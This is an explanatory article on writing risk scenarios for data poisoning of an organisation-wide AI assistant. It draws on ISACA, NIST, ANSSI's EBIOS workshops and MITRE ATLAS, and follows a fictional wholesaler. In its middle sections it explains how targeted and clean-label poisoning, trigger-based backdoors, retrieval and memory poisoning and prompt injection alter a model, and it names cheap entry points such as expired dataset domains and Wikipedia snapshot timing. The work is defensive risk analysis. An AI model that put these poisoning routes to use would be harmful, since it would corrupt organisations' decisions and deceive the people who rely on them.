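# Building Risk Scenarios for Data Poisoning of an Organisation-Wide AI Model

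## Risk scenarios, data poisoning and the organisation-wide model

A risk scenario is a short account of who or what causes an event, how it happens, what it affects and what loss follows. Organisations write them to decide where to spend money on security and which risks to accept. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how an AI model behaves. An organisation may run one AI model, bought or built, that many departments use for tasks such as drafting letters, sorting invoices, comparing bids and answering customers. Anyone who can corrupt that model's training data may be able to distort the work of several departments at once. A scenario has to show how that could happen in enough detail for someone to check it.

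### From a worry to a scenario

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and manage information technology, has long built its risk guidance around scenarios. Its COBIT 5 for Risk guidance divides a scenario into five components, which Normann, in *Risk scenarios*, a slide deck from the Norwegian agency Sikt, sets out roughly as follows:

- the actor who generates the threat;
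- the threat type, which may be malicious, accidental, a failed process or a natural event;
- the event itself, such as disclosure, interruption, theft or destruction;
- the asset, meaning anything of value on which the event acts;
- time, for instance how long the event lasts.

ISACA's *Risk IT Framework, 2nd Edition* (2022) lists six components of a risk scenario: actor, intent, threat event, asset, effect and timing. The new list suits data poisoning better than the older one, which had no separate entries for intent (what the attacker wants) or effect (what the organisation loses).

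Against either list, "our AI could be poisoned" is hardly a scenario. It has a threat type and a vague asset, and nothing else. Suppose that a building-supplies wholesaler has bought a language model, fine-tunes it every quarter (that is, trains it further on the company's own documents) and lets purchasing, legal, personnel and customer service use it. A proper scenario for that company might run:

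> An account manager at a pallet supplier can upload files to the wholesaler's vendor portal, and his contract comes up for renewal in the autumn. In the six weeks before the quarterly fine-tuning run, he uploads sixty product notes and comparison sheets that rate his firm above its rivals. Nobody reviews portal files before they enter the training set. The updated assistant then favours his firm when buyers ask it to compare bids, and the wholesaler overpays for pallets until an internal audit nine months later.

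The actor is an outsider with legitimate access who wants to keep a contract. The event is an improper change to training data. The assets are the assistant and the purchasing decisions that rely on it. Timing is the easiest component to leave out, but it matters a good deal for poisoning because the attacker acts weeks before the training run and the loss builds up for months after it. ISACA asks scenario writers to record this lag between event and impact.

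The same framework separates threat events, vulnerabilities and loss events. In this scenario, the upload is the threat event, the missing review the vulnerability and the overpayment the loss event. ISACA complains that staff often list unpatched systems as risks when these only contribute to risk. Listing "we fine-tune on unreviewed files" as a risk is the same mistake. The risk can't be analysed until somebody says who would exploit the gap and what it would cost.

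A narrative of this length suits an analyst. For a board paper or a risk register, Tony Martin-Vegue, writing for ISACA, recommends reducing it to one sentence. His template, from the OpenFAIR standard, has slots for the threat actor, the effect, the asset and, optionally, the method. The wholesaler's version could read: "A supplier's account manager corrupts the integrity of the assistant's bid comparisons by planting biased documents in the vendor portal, resulting in overpriced contracts."

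ISACA now tests this skill for AI specifically. In April 2026 it launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR). Candidates must already hold one of 25 other certifications, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* lists "AI Risk Scenario Identification and Assessment" as the first topic in the largest domain, which makes up 42% of the exam.

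### Top-down and bottom-up

The wholesaler could reach its pallet scenario by working top-down or bottom-up. In the top-down approach, managers start with business objectives, such as keeping the cost of goods low, delivering on time and staying within employment law. They then ask which failures of the assistant could defeat each objective, and identify skewed bid comparisons as a threat to keeping costs low. In the bottom-up approach, analysts start with an important system or a generic list of threats and fit each threat to the company. For example, they take "poisoning of fine-tuning data" from the list, trace which folders feed the fine-tuning run, and arrive at the vendor portal.

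ISACA's *IT Scenario Analysis in Enterprise Risk Management* (2011) recommends using both at once. The generic list keeps people from overlooking a risk, and the business objectives keep the result tied to something the organisation cares about. The later framework adds a warning that bottom-up work on its own may obscure business impact. With poisoning it is easy to picture each route failing alone. Managers who have no idea that user ratings feed back into training will never list ratings as a danger. Analysts left to themselves will produce an inventory of data pipelines in which no buyer or lawyer recognises a problem of their own. (EBIOS Risk Manager, a French method, also moves between the business and technical levels.)

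In the 2011 article, the team works from the bottom up, turning generic scenarios into concrete ones, and then checks them from the top down against business objectives. It refines the scenarios according to how critical the unit is and cuts the set to a manageable size. It keeps the discarded scenarios on a list for the next round and adds an "unspecified event" to cover incidents that nobody foresaw. Keeping the discarded scenarios is especially useful for data poisoning, because a scenario about poisoned user ratings may be pointless this year, when nobody uses the ratings, and urgent next year, when the supplier begins to train on them.

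The number of scenarios has to be cut. Six places where data enters, three kinds of poisoning, five kinds of actor and eight departments already give 720 combinations, while ISACA expects an enterprise to end up with at least a few dozen scenarios for all of its IT. Normann likes scenarios for the big picture but would not use them to assess a specific system, and he finds them time-consuming. His advice is hard to apply to an organisation-wide model, which is one specific system with effects across the enterprise. ISACA's 2011 article seems a better guide for such a model, because it reserves detailed scenarios for critical entities and allows these to cut across organisational units.

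### How planted examples change a model

A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples as closely as possible. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the error on one example. Given $n$ honest examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with the desired output, and $m$ planted ones $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

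$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j\big).$$

Nothing in the formula marks the second group as false. The total error falls whenever the model agrees with the planted examples, so training pushes the parameters towards agreement. In a language model, the input is text and the output is the next token (a word or part of one), so a single planted document supplies hundreds of examples. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand counterparts therefore warn in joint guidance that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic.

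A toy model shows why a small number of planted documents can matter. The model is a single number for how often a bid comparison should favour the pallet supplier. If training minimises squared error, the best number is the average of the examples. With twenty honest comparisons, four of which favour the supplier, that average is 0.20. Adding sixty planted comparisons that all favour the supplier raises it to 64/80, or 0.80. In a training set of a million documents, those sixty make up about 0.006% of the total but three quarters of the examples on this subject.

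Real language models share parameters across subjects instead of keeping a separate average for each supplier, so honest examples elsewhere in the data can weaken the effect of the planted ones. The toy case therefore shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev (2025) states that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can induce failures. A well-known experiment with 250 planted documents examined whether their share of the data or their number matters more.

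NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks classifies poisoning by what the attacker wants from the model. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance until people can no longer rely on it. In early work on spam filters, researchers planted spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, and the filters began to block legitimate messages. Similarly, a disgruntled clerk might randomly relabel thousands of old expense claims, and the retrained assistant would then sort everyone's claims so badly that finance goes back to sorting them by hand. Crude methods like this may require tampering with a large share of the data, and the damage usually shows in ordinary accuracy figures.

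Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. A poisoned accounts assistant might pass duplicate invoices from one vendor while catching everyone else's. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them in good faith. NIST regards targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against, but it also notes that nearly all the clean-label techniques it lists had been tested only on images. Those techniques may not carry over unchanged to text.

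A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers first demonstrated one in 2017, using a small patch on images that made a classifier misclassify them. In an office, a backdoored tool for screening outgoing email might let through any attachment with a particular reference code in its footer. An insider who knows the code could then add it to the customer list and email the list out. For language models, NIST describes triggers that work as a universal jailbreak, a phrase that switches off the model's restrictions.

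The backdoor scenario therefore needs an extra step. Somebody has to place the code in the footer, whereas the duplicate invoices in the vendor scenario arrive in the ordinary course of business. NIST observes that backdoor attacks were the only ones in the literature to require control of both the training data and the later input. A writer who proposes a backdoor should explain who delivers the trigger and how. The boundary between backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning is less clear for language models. NIST classes one attack as targeted poisoning even though it uses a trigger phrase in the user's query to spoil the answer.

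### Where the data comes in

Few organisations own all the data needed to train a model, and few can build one themselves, as Vassilev points out. The data behind an organisation-wide model thus passes through many hands. An entry point is a place where someone can add or change data from which the model learns, and for a company like the wholesaler the map would look something like this:

| Entry point | Who usually controls it | Who can put data there |
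|---|---|---|
| Supplier's pre-training data | The model's supplier | Anyone who publishes on sites that the supplier copies |
| Public datasets | The dataset's curator and the owners of the sites it draws on | Volunteer editors; buyers of lapsed web addresses |
| Internal documents | The department that keeps each store; the data team that selects from it | Staff, contractors, partners with upload rights |
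| Outside labelling | The labelling firm, under a contract with the organisation or the supplier | Individual labellers |
| User ratings | The team or supplier that runs the assistant | Everyone with a rating button |
| Logged conversations | The team or supplier that runs the assistant | Every user, and anyone whose text users paste in |

The wholesaler has the least visibility into the stages at the top of the table. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a supplier fits a model to large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. The Australian guidance advises customers to ask the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens that assurance considerably, because a supplier who has barely looked can honestly sign it, and the guidance describes filtering at web scale as best-effort. The supplier, or someone upstream of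 it, could also deliver a model with tampered parameters. NIST calls this model poisoning and cites research in which backdoors planted this way survived the customer's own fine-tuning.

Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored content, so whoever buys an expired address can change what later users download. The Australian Cyber Security Centre repeats researchers' 2023 estimates that roughly $1,000 buys enough control of many such datasets to poison them effectively, and that $60 would be enough in one case. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so an attacker who edits just before a snapshot can get a falsehood into the copy before volunteers correct it. The same analysis estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to this. These figures indicate how easily an attacker could place data, but they do not establish that a given supplier trained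 on it or that the wholesaler's assistant would answer differently as a result.

The organisation curates its own internal documents. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, advises keeping training data in separate areas for data engineering, training and live operation, each with its own access rights. This protects data only once it has arrived, as do the digital signatures and hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) that the government agencies recommend. The pallet supplier's sheets were biased before anyone collected them, so a signature added on arrival would only show that the biased sheets hadn't changed since. Security at this entry point depends on who is allowed to write to the source folder, and the folder's owner may never have thought of it as training data.

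Outside labellers give the model its examples of right and wrong answers. NIST notes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, may deliberately draw on many people. An attacker who controls labels has an easier task than the clean-label attacker, because a few wrong labels on the chosen case can be enough.

When a company trains its model on ratings and conversation logs, users can influence what the model learns. OWASP points out that if a model keeps learning from data collected in operation, part of its training data is in the live system and needs the same protection there. NIST describes the danger in industrial plants, where operators retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector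 to ignore a later attack. A customer could attempt something similar by asking the wholesaler's assistant the same loaded question every day, provided that the conversations are used for training. If the company uses its ratings and logs only for a monthly report, they give an attacker no entry point. Whoever runs the pipeline can confirm how they are used.

### Attacks and errors that resemble poisoning

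People also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't change the model, and a scenario that confuses the two kinds of attack will lead to the wrong repair. NIST distinguishes attackers by what they control. Some can change training data, some can change documents or web pages that the system reads while it works, and some can only send it queries.

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval poisoning plants false content in those documents. The model's parameters don't change, so if the wholesaler deletes the false price sheet and refreshes its search index, the answers become correct again. OWASP recommends protecting retrieval stores as strictly as training data, because both influence what the model does. That is sensible, but retrieval poisoning and training-data poisoning differ in when the harm starts and what ends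 it.

Attackers can exploit an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, in a similar way. A planted note that a certain customer has already passed the credit check will affect later answers until someone finds and removes it, but only for users who share that memory. Prompt injection plants instructions instead of facts. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The attacker may type the instructions directly or hide them in an email that the assistant will read for someone else. Removing the email generally stops the attack, unless the assistant has already followed an instruction to write something into its memory or a file.

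Poisoned training data is harder to clean up, because deleting the sixty comparison sheets does not change parameters that training has already fitted to them. NIST describes two ways to remove the influence of particular records, in a discussion of personal data that also applies here. One is to retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version. The other is to adjust the parameters to remove the influence approximately, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. The same file can also be used for both retrieval and training. If the assistant retrieves a false price sheet from the shared drive today and the data team trains on it next quarter, that single upload belongs in two scenarios with different timings and remedies.

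Honest errors can produce the same wrong answers as an attack. The government agencies list duplicate records, missing descriptions of what the data means, and data drift, which is a change over time in the data the system receives, such as a field that switches from miles to kilometres. Their rule of thumb is that slow changes in performance suggest drift while abrupt ones suggest an attacker. The rule suits availability poisoning but is a poor guide to a targeted attack or a backdoor, which may leave average performance almost unchanged. A clumsy software update can also cause an abrupt change without any malice. ISACA's threat type includes accidents, so the wholesaler can write scenarios for them too. It should not call them poisoning, because screening insiders and suppliers will do little to prevent errors such as a wrong unit of measurement.

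### One model, many departments

If each of the wholesaler's departments had its own model, trained on its own files, the pallet supplier's sheets would affect only purchasing's model. With a shared model, training on any department's files adjusts the same parameters, so the sheets can affect the answers every department gets. Legal may get a summary of a dispute that is more favourable to the supplier, and customer service may recommend his pallets. NIST similarly notes that a weakness in a foundation model, a large general model on which other companies build their products, can affect a wide range of applications and users. An organisation-wide model carries the same risk on a smaller scale, and because it is usually built on a foundation model, it is usually exposed to that model's weaknesses too.

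How far a corruption spreads depends on its type. Availability poisoning would affect nearly everyone, a backdoor matters only where its trigger appears, and a targeted attack may seriously harm one department while the others notice nothing. A scenario's writer who claims that poisoning would affect the whole organisation therefore has to support that claim department by department. Relying on one shared model also rules out a defence suggested in the agencies' guidance, which is to combine several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them and the majority will still answer correctly. However, a single model leaves only one training process to guard, and many more people might spot a wrong answer, though they may well not tell one another.

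No single department sees the whole data supply either. At the wholesaler, procurement holds the contract with the model's supplier, while IT runs the assistant and keeps the logs. Legal and personnel know their own archives but not which folders the data team copies, and another team may own the vendor portal. ISACA notes that responsibility for IT risk varies widely between organisations. In many financial institutions, for example, the business lines own the risk and the chief risk officer only oversees it. So in the pallet scenario, purchasing bears the loss, while the people who could have prevented it work elsewhere and have no particular reason to think about pallets.

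### Relevance, plausibility, likelihood and credibility

Someone who reads a draft scenario is sure to object that it is unrealistic, which can mean at least four things. One is that the scenario is not relevant to the organisation's own model, data, attackers and objectives. For example, an attack that poisons photographs is irrelevant to a wholesaler whose assistant handles only text, however well researchers have documented it.

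A scenario is plausible if every step could happen, given what is known. If portal files never enter the training set, the pallet scenario is implausible, however much detail it gives about the account manager's motives. Likelihood is how probable the scenario is within a stated period, and it can be low even when the scenario is clearly plausible. If each of five steps has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario's probability is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

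A scenario is credible if the evidence in front of decision-makers gives them good reason to accept it as relevant and plausible. A plausible scenario may still lack credibility because its author cannot show where the portal files go. An alarming headline may persuade a board without giving it good reason to accept the scenario.

Professional sources differ on the qualities a risk scenario should have. ISACA's 2011 article gives the criterion as "most relevant and probable" in one place and "relevance and realism" in another. ISACA's later framework uses "plausible and relevant" and leaves estimates of frequency to the analysis that follows. *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (FAIR Institute, 2025), by contrast, defines a scenario as a time-bound, probable loss event. For poisoning, ISACA's later approach seems safer, because if a scenario must be probable before anyone writes it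 down, a rare but ruinous attack may drop off the list before anyone has estimated its frequency. Rating scales have the same weakness when raters have not agreed which of the four qualities they are grading.

Practitioners who accept these definitions still disagree about what counts as a good reason to believe a scenario. Some start with stakeholders, because they think the people who own, build, supply and use the model know best where its data comes from and which losses would be serious. Others start with threat intelligence, which is assessed information about attackers and their recent activity, and give most weight to what has already happened to similar organisations. A third group relies on adversarial testing and would accept a poisoning scenario once someone has carried out the attack under controlled conditions on the model or a copy of it.

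## The case for starting with stakeholders

Nobody at the wholesaler could have written the pallet scenario alone. The buyers know that the pallet contract is up for renewal in the autumn and that they rarely check the assistant's bid comparisons. The owner of the vendor portal knows that suppliers can upload almost anything. A data engineer knows that the quarterly fine-tuning run copies the portal's folder. None of these facts is alarming by itself, and the people who know them may never have met. Stakeholders include all of these people, as well as anyone who is affected by the model or answers for its risk. It makes sense to start with them because whoever builds a poisoning scenario has to combine facts like these, which outsiders don't have.

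### What only insiders know

A warehouse manager knows that a rack might come down on someone if the assistant misquotes the load rating of a shelf bracket, which an engineer might see as one error among hundreds. ISACA's advice to begin scenarios with business objectives relies on this kind of knowledge. In the method sheets that accompany *EBIOS Risk Manager*, the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommends drawing up the severity scale with the business teams who will use it. Its checklist of impacts extends well beyond financial losses and includes a loss of independence in judgement or decisions. That impact fits a poisoned assistant rather well, since the wholesaler's buyers would still believe they had chosen the pallets themselves after the assistant had steered their choice.

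No department sees the whole data supply, so somebody has to bring the departments together. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) includes this in its Map function. Before an organisation measures any risk, people from several disciplines establish what the system is for, who uses it, in what setting, and which components come from third parties. At the wholesaler, the portal's owner and the data engineer would then talk to each other, perhaps for the first time.

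Insiders also know which controls people really use. The 2019 English edition of ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* gives the example of a company whose rules require everyone to log in with a personal account, but whose business software can only be administered through a shared one. An auditor who read only the policy would miss this problem, which the administrator would quickly mention. Similarly, a rule that someone reviews every new training file could remain in the policy long after the reviewer has changed jobs and the reviews have stopped.

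People who hold this view can accept that threat reports and tests matter, but they want to consult stakeholders first. A tester with a month can check only a few of the assistant's behaviours, so somebody has to tell her that supplier comparisons matter more than the tone of holiday emails. ANSSI lists guiding a penetration test (an authorised attack on one's own system) among the uses of its workshops. When a team rates outside parties, ANSSI prefers stated criteria to expert judgement alone.

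### The five EBIOS workshops

According to ANSSI's *Référentiel SecNumedu FC Formation à la méthode EBIOS RM*, a specification for training courses, the method builds a shared view of risk among decision-makers, business leads and operational staff. Of the three bodies, ANSSI gives the most detailed instructions for getting there. The 2019 text sets out five workshops:

| Workshop | Who attends | Suggested length | Limit on volume |
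|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and security baseline | Top management, business teams, chief information security officer (CISO), IT | 1 to 3 half-days | 5 to 10 business assets |
| 2. Risk origins | Top management (at least at the end), business teams, CISO; possibly a threat analyst | 2 hours to 1 day | 3 to 6 pairs of attacker and aim |
| 3. Strategic scenarios | Business teams, functional architects, CISO; possibly a cybersecurity specialist | 1 to 3 half-days | 1 to 3 attack paths per pair |
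| 4. Operational scenarios | CISO, IT; possibly a cybersecurity specialist | 1 to 3 half-days | At most two rounds between workshops 3 and 4 |
| 5. Risk treatment | As for workshop 1 | 2 to 4 half-days | None |

The meetings take between just under three days and seven and a half days in total, and ANSSI does not count preparation or writing up.

In the first workshop, the team lists the organisation's missions and the business assets they depend on, meaning information or processes worth protecting. It then lists feared events, rates the severity of each from minor to critical, and checks which standard security rules the organisation follows. For poisoning, the team would list "choosing suppliers" as a business asset, with the assistant, the training set and the vendor portal under it as supporting assets. A feared event might be "bid comparisons favour one supplier for more than a quarter".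 This workshop also covers accidents, because ANSSI deals with them through the standard rules and keeps its scenarios for deliberate attacks. The wholesaler would handle a mix-up of miles and kilometres here.

In the second workshop, the team pairs each possible attacker with an aim. ANSSI's method sheets suggest types of attacker such as the dismissed employee, the service provider whose contract was not renewed and the unfair competitor. For poisoning, the team might write "account manager at the pallet supplier, to keep the contract" and "dismissed clerk, to wreck the sorting of expense claims". ANSSI's *Identifier et caractériser les sources de risque*, a revised sheet on attackers, counts an organisation and the specialists it hires as one attacker. So if the account manager paid a copywriter to produce the sixty product sheets, the team would still record one attacker-aim pair. The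 team scores the pairs and keeps the most relevant.

The third workshop begins with stakeholders, in ANSSI's narrower sense of outside parties such as suppliers and partners. The team rates how much the organisation depends on each party, how deep its access goes, how mature its security is and how far the organisation trusts it. ANSSI's running example is a fictional vaccine maker that sends its laboratories far more data than they need. Restricting the data lowers the laboratories' access score from 3 to 2 and their threat level from 2.25 to 1.5. The wholesaler could do something similar by accepting only price lists in a fixed format from the pallet supplier. The team then considers which business asset an attacker would aim for and whether an outside party offers an easier way in. Poisoning paths might run through the vendor portal or an employee of the labelling firm.

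In the fourth workshop, the team breaks each path into technical steps and judges how likely the attacker is to succeed. ANSSI's example groups the steps under knowing, entering, finding and exploiting. The account manager would have to learn the date of the fine-tuning run, upload his sheets, get them into the folder that the run copies and wait for a buyer to ask for a comparison.

Managers return for the fifth workshop to decide which risks to accept and which to reduce, by when and at whose expense. For poisoning, they might fund a review of portal files before training, or tell buyers to compare large bids by hand. The vaccine maker's IT provider resists the proposed security measures, so management leaves that risk high and considers replacing the provider or buying a stake in it. A wholesaler whose model supplier refuses to discuss its training data probably couldn't buy a large enough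 stake to influence the supplier.

The team discards material at every stage. The training slides for ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2022) show that it keeps only the most serious feared events, the most relevant pairs and the most threatening outside parties. Three to six pairs with one to three paths each give 3 to 18 scenarios, which is manageable compared with the wholesaler's 720 possible combinations of entry point, attack, actor and department.

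This narrowing can leave out the events most relevant to poisoning. Of the vaccine maker's seven feared events, the two that most resemble poisoning are falsified quality-control results, which it rates critical, and altered research data that lead to a faulty vaccine formula. Neither appears in the five final scenarios, three of which concern stolen research, one a halt in production and one misdirected deliveries. ANSSI provides a remedy in the fifth workshop, where the team looks for serious feared events that no scenario covers and may repeat the middle workshops to fill the gap. Anyone using EBIOS for poisoning should treat that check as compulsory, because theft and stoppages are much easier to picture than data corrupted without anyone noticing.

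The current French edition, ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), keeps the 2019 lengths and the basic limits on volume, but several additions help with poisoning:

- The third workshop includes someone who knows the contracts with outside parties, usually from purchasing or legal.
- Teams may keep more than six pairs for a complex system, which an organisation-wide model surely is.
- Teams record the reasons for their ratings, so that the next review can revisit them.
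- A planned measure does not lower an outside party's threat level until someone has put it in place. The wholesaler can't take credit for a review of portal files that starts next spring.
- In the fourth workshop, teams look for the limits of existing controls. ANSSI mentions a firewall that lets malicious content through inside permitted traffic. The poisoning equivalent is a virus scanner that passes a perfectly clean file full of false claims.

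The 2024 edition tells the team to stop after the first workshop and fix basic security if the gaps are too large. This applies, for example, to a company where forty people share the password to the training folder.

### Who has to be in the room

ANSSI designed EBIOS for information systems in general, and a team that follows it literally could overlook the training data. The method sheets list supporting assets from servers to paper documents and informal conversations, but have no entry for a training set or a trained model. The standard participants include nobody who looks after training data. Business teams are also absent from the fourth workshop, where someone needs to judge whether a false product sheet would look odd to a buyer. ANSSI lets a team add anyone useful to any workshop, and for poisoning these additions matter more than the standard participants.

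| Who | What they alone can supply |
|---|---|
| Business owners, such as the head of purchasing | Which wrong answers would cost money or hurt someone, and how long they would go unnoticed |
| Data owners | Who can write to each folder, and why they have that right |
| Model engineers | Which folders, ratings and logs really reach training, on what dates, and whether they can restore an earlier version |
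| Security | Which accounts have shown odd activity, and which changes to data would raise an alert |
| Procurement | Which suppliers have most to gain, and what the model's supplier has promised |
| Legal | Which decisions carry legal duties, and what the contracts allow the company to inspect |
| The labelling supplier | Who does the labelling, how the firm checks their work, and whether it subcontracts |
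| Everyday users | What they paste in, which answers they trust, and which checks they skip |
| Whoever accepts the remaining risk | How much loss is tolerable, and the authority to decide |

One person can fill several of these roles. In a small firm, the head of purchasing may well be the business owner, data owner and procurement representative. The labelling supplier can answer questions that nobody else can, but it is also an entry point for poisoned data and has a contract to protect. It makes sense to invite its representative for the part on labelling, and to wait until that person has left before discussing what a dishonest labeller could do.

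ANSSI calls it essential to identify in the first workshop who will accept the remaining risk. If that person is absent, a session can produce good scenarios but no decision. But a clerk may not mention the checks she skips when a senior manager is in the room, so the session has to give her another way to raise them.

### One session in working order

ANSSI specifies who attends and what they produce, but lets the facilitator decide much of how the discussion runs. For one shared model, a half-day session covering roughly the same material as the second and third workshops could run as follows.

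1. A week beforehand, the facilitator sends out two pages. They describe what the assistant does for each department and show the map of entry points, with gaps wherever nobody is sure. She leaves out finished scenarios, because people who have just read one about pallets will probably write five more about pallets.
2. For the first fifteen minutes, everyone writes alone and in silence. Each person notes which wrong answer would do most harm, who might want it and how that person could reach the data. The silence keeps the head of department from setting the agenda, whatever the evidence turns out to be on how well groups perform.
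3. The facilitator reads the entries aloud without names and merges the duplicates. Nobody criticises an idea yet. ANSSI gives similar advice about attackers and aims, telling teams to start rating pairs once they have stopped producing new ones.
4. The group traces each idea through the entry points, which takes about half the session. Who places the data, and where? Who would have to approve it? When does training pick it up, and which department acts on the result? Someone in the room has to answer each question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
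5. The facilitator writes down disagreements, with names, reasons and the fact that would settle each one.
6. Every scenario that survives gets an owner and a date.

Suppose a customer-service clerk has written about a customer who keeps asking the assistant the same loaded question. The model engineer confirms that training doesn't use the conversation logs, so the group sets the idea aside. It then considers a buyer's note about the pallet supplier. The portal's owner confirms that nobody reviews uploads. The engineer checks the training configuration and finds the portal folder listed, although the security manager was sure that portal files never reached training. This scenario is now much more credible, and the group needed the buyer, the portal owner and the engineer to establish that.

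Tracing also shows where the group is guessing. If three people say they don't know who chooses the files, the scenario isn't ready for a risk register. Somebody has to find out first, because the group can't settle the question by voting.

The vaccine maker example shows why disagreements are worth recording. The company's universities and chemical suppliers fall in the zone where the method calls for control, yet the project manager leaves them out of the scenarios after talking to the CISO. ANSSI defends his right to do so because the ratings only support a decision that belongs to the project's leadership. That seems fair, but a reader two years later would want to know whether anyone objected. In the wholesaler's case, the note might read: "The security team doubts that sixty files could shift the answers. A test on a copy of the model would settle it."

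The owner of a scenario finds its missing facts and keeps it up to date. This will usually be someone close to the data, such as the portal's owner. The manager who accepts the risk is a poor choice because she lacks the time to trace files and has little reason to reopen a matter she has already signed off.

### Questions for people who do not build models

A payroll clerk who hears "Could someone poison our training data?" will shrug, and rightly. She can say a great deal about her own work, though, and the facilitator can put these questions to her or to anyone else who only uses the assistant:

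- Which of the assistant's answers do you act on without checking?
- Which wrong answer would cause the most trouble before anyone noticed, and who would notice first?
- Who would gain if the assistant leaned slightly in their favour?
- Who outside the company can send files to a folder that your team keeps?
- Which check does the procedure require that people skip in a busy week?
- When an answer looks odd, what do you do with it, and whom do you tell?
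- Has anyone left your team on bad terms since the last training run?

The answers need some interpretation. "I just ask it again" means nobody is keeping a record of wrong answers, so the company could take months to spot a pattern. "We always use the template from the shared drive" identifies a single file that shapes hundreds of letters, and the data team may be training on every one of them. The question about who would gain tends to suit buyers and salespeople, who think about other people's incentives all day, but engineers may find it harder.

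### Interviews and tabletop exercises

Some of these questions work better in private. A clerk might admit to an interviewer, but not in front of her manager, that she approves invoices without opening them if the assistant has passed them. Interviews also suit people who can't give up half a day, such as warehouse staff or the labelling firm's supervisors. Their weakness is that no other stakeholder is there to correct a mistake. The security manager would have told an interviewer that portal files never reach training, and nobody would have corrected him. It makes sense to interview first, then bring the answers into the workshop without names, alongside the entries from the silent lists.

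In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident as it unfolds and decide what they would do. On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with private companies, brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. For four hours, they practised how their organisations would cooperate and share information during an incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) names the best-known companies that took part.

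Poisoning fell within the exercise's scope. *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (Friedman, 2024) quotes the organisers' definition of an AI incident, which covers threats to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of an AI system. This doesn't show that the participants rehearsed a poisoning attack. Axios reported that CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at the time. The agency's web page on the exercise has since listed a scenario document.

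The stated aims of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* were for participants to find weaknesses in response plans, information sharing and resilience, which concern what happens once an incident has begun. Such an exercise serves a different purpose from a workshop, because the organisers choose the scenario in advance and the participants find out whether they could cope with it. The format also leaves little time for individuals to share what they know about their own data. With 50 people and four hours, each would have under five minutes to speak.

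A tabletop exercise is more useful to the wholesaler after the workshop, when it has a scenario worth rehearsing. The facilitator could open with internal audit discovering that the company has overpaid for pallets for nine months, then ask who can switch the assistant off, who has to agree, which other departments need a warning, and whether the engineers can restore the model from before the autumn run. If nobody has kept that version, the team should raise the scenario's estimate of the loss.

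## The case for starting with threat intelligence

A good workshop could leave the wholesaler's security manager with thirty scenarios, each defended by someone who knows the business, but only enough money to deal with four. People who start with threat intelligence argue that a team can always imagine more scenarios than its budget can cover, so they would sort the thirty by whether an attacker has done anything similar before or has shown signs of wanting to.

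MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, calls this approach threat-informed defence. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide to choosing security controls, concedes that nobody can know every hostile act in advance but maintains that defenders can anticipate many. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's rulebook for testing banks, similarly tells scenario writers to focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible".

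Supporters also argue against starting with stakeholders, because insiders know their own company but most have never dealt with an attacker. A buyer who has found the pallet supplier irritating for years will readily believe that the supplier's account manager would cheat. But the buyer is poorly placed to judge whether suppliers do such things, because that requires evidence from other companies. The evidence does not have to involve AI. The account manager's method may be new, but suppliers were rigging bids and paying bribes with the same aim long before anyone fine-tuned a model.

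### What each source can support

ATLAS divides an attack into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how). Its case studies show how techniques combine in whole attacks. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release, and EC-Council, a training company, gives a later figure of 57 case studies. The September release also began to grade techniques by the evidence behind them. For example, "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new website filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Anyone who cites ATLAS in a scenario should check the grade first, because some techniques may have worked only in a laboratory.

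ATLAS case studies need the same care. Kressel and colleagues explain that ATLAS draws on demonstrations by researchers and hired attackers as well as on observed attacks, although CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. ATLAS is good evidence that a method exists and of how its steps fit together, but not of how often anyone uses it.

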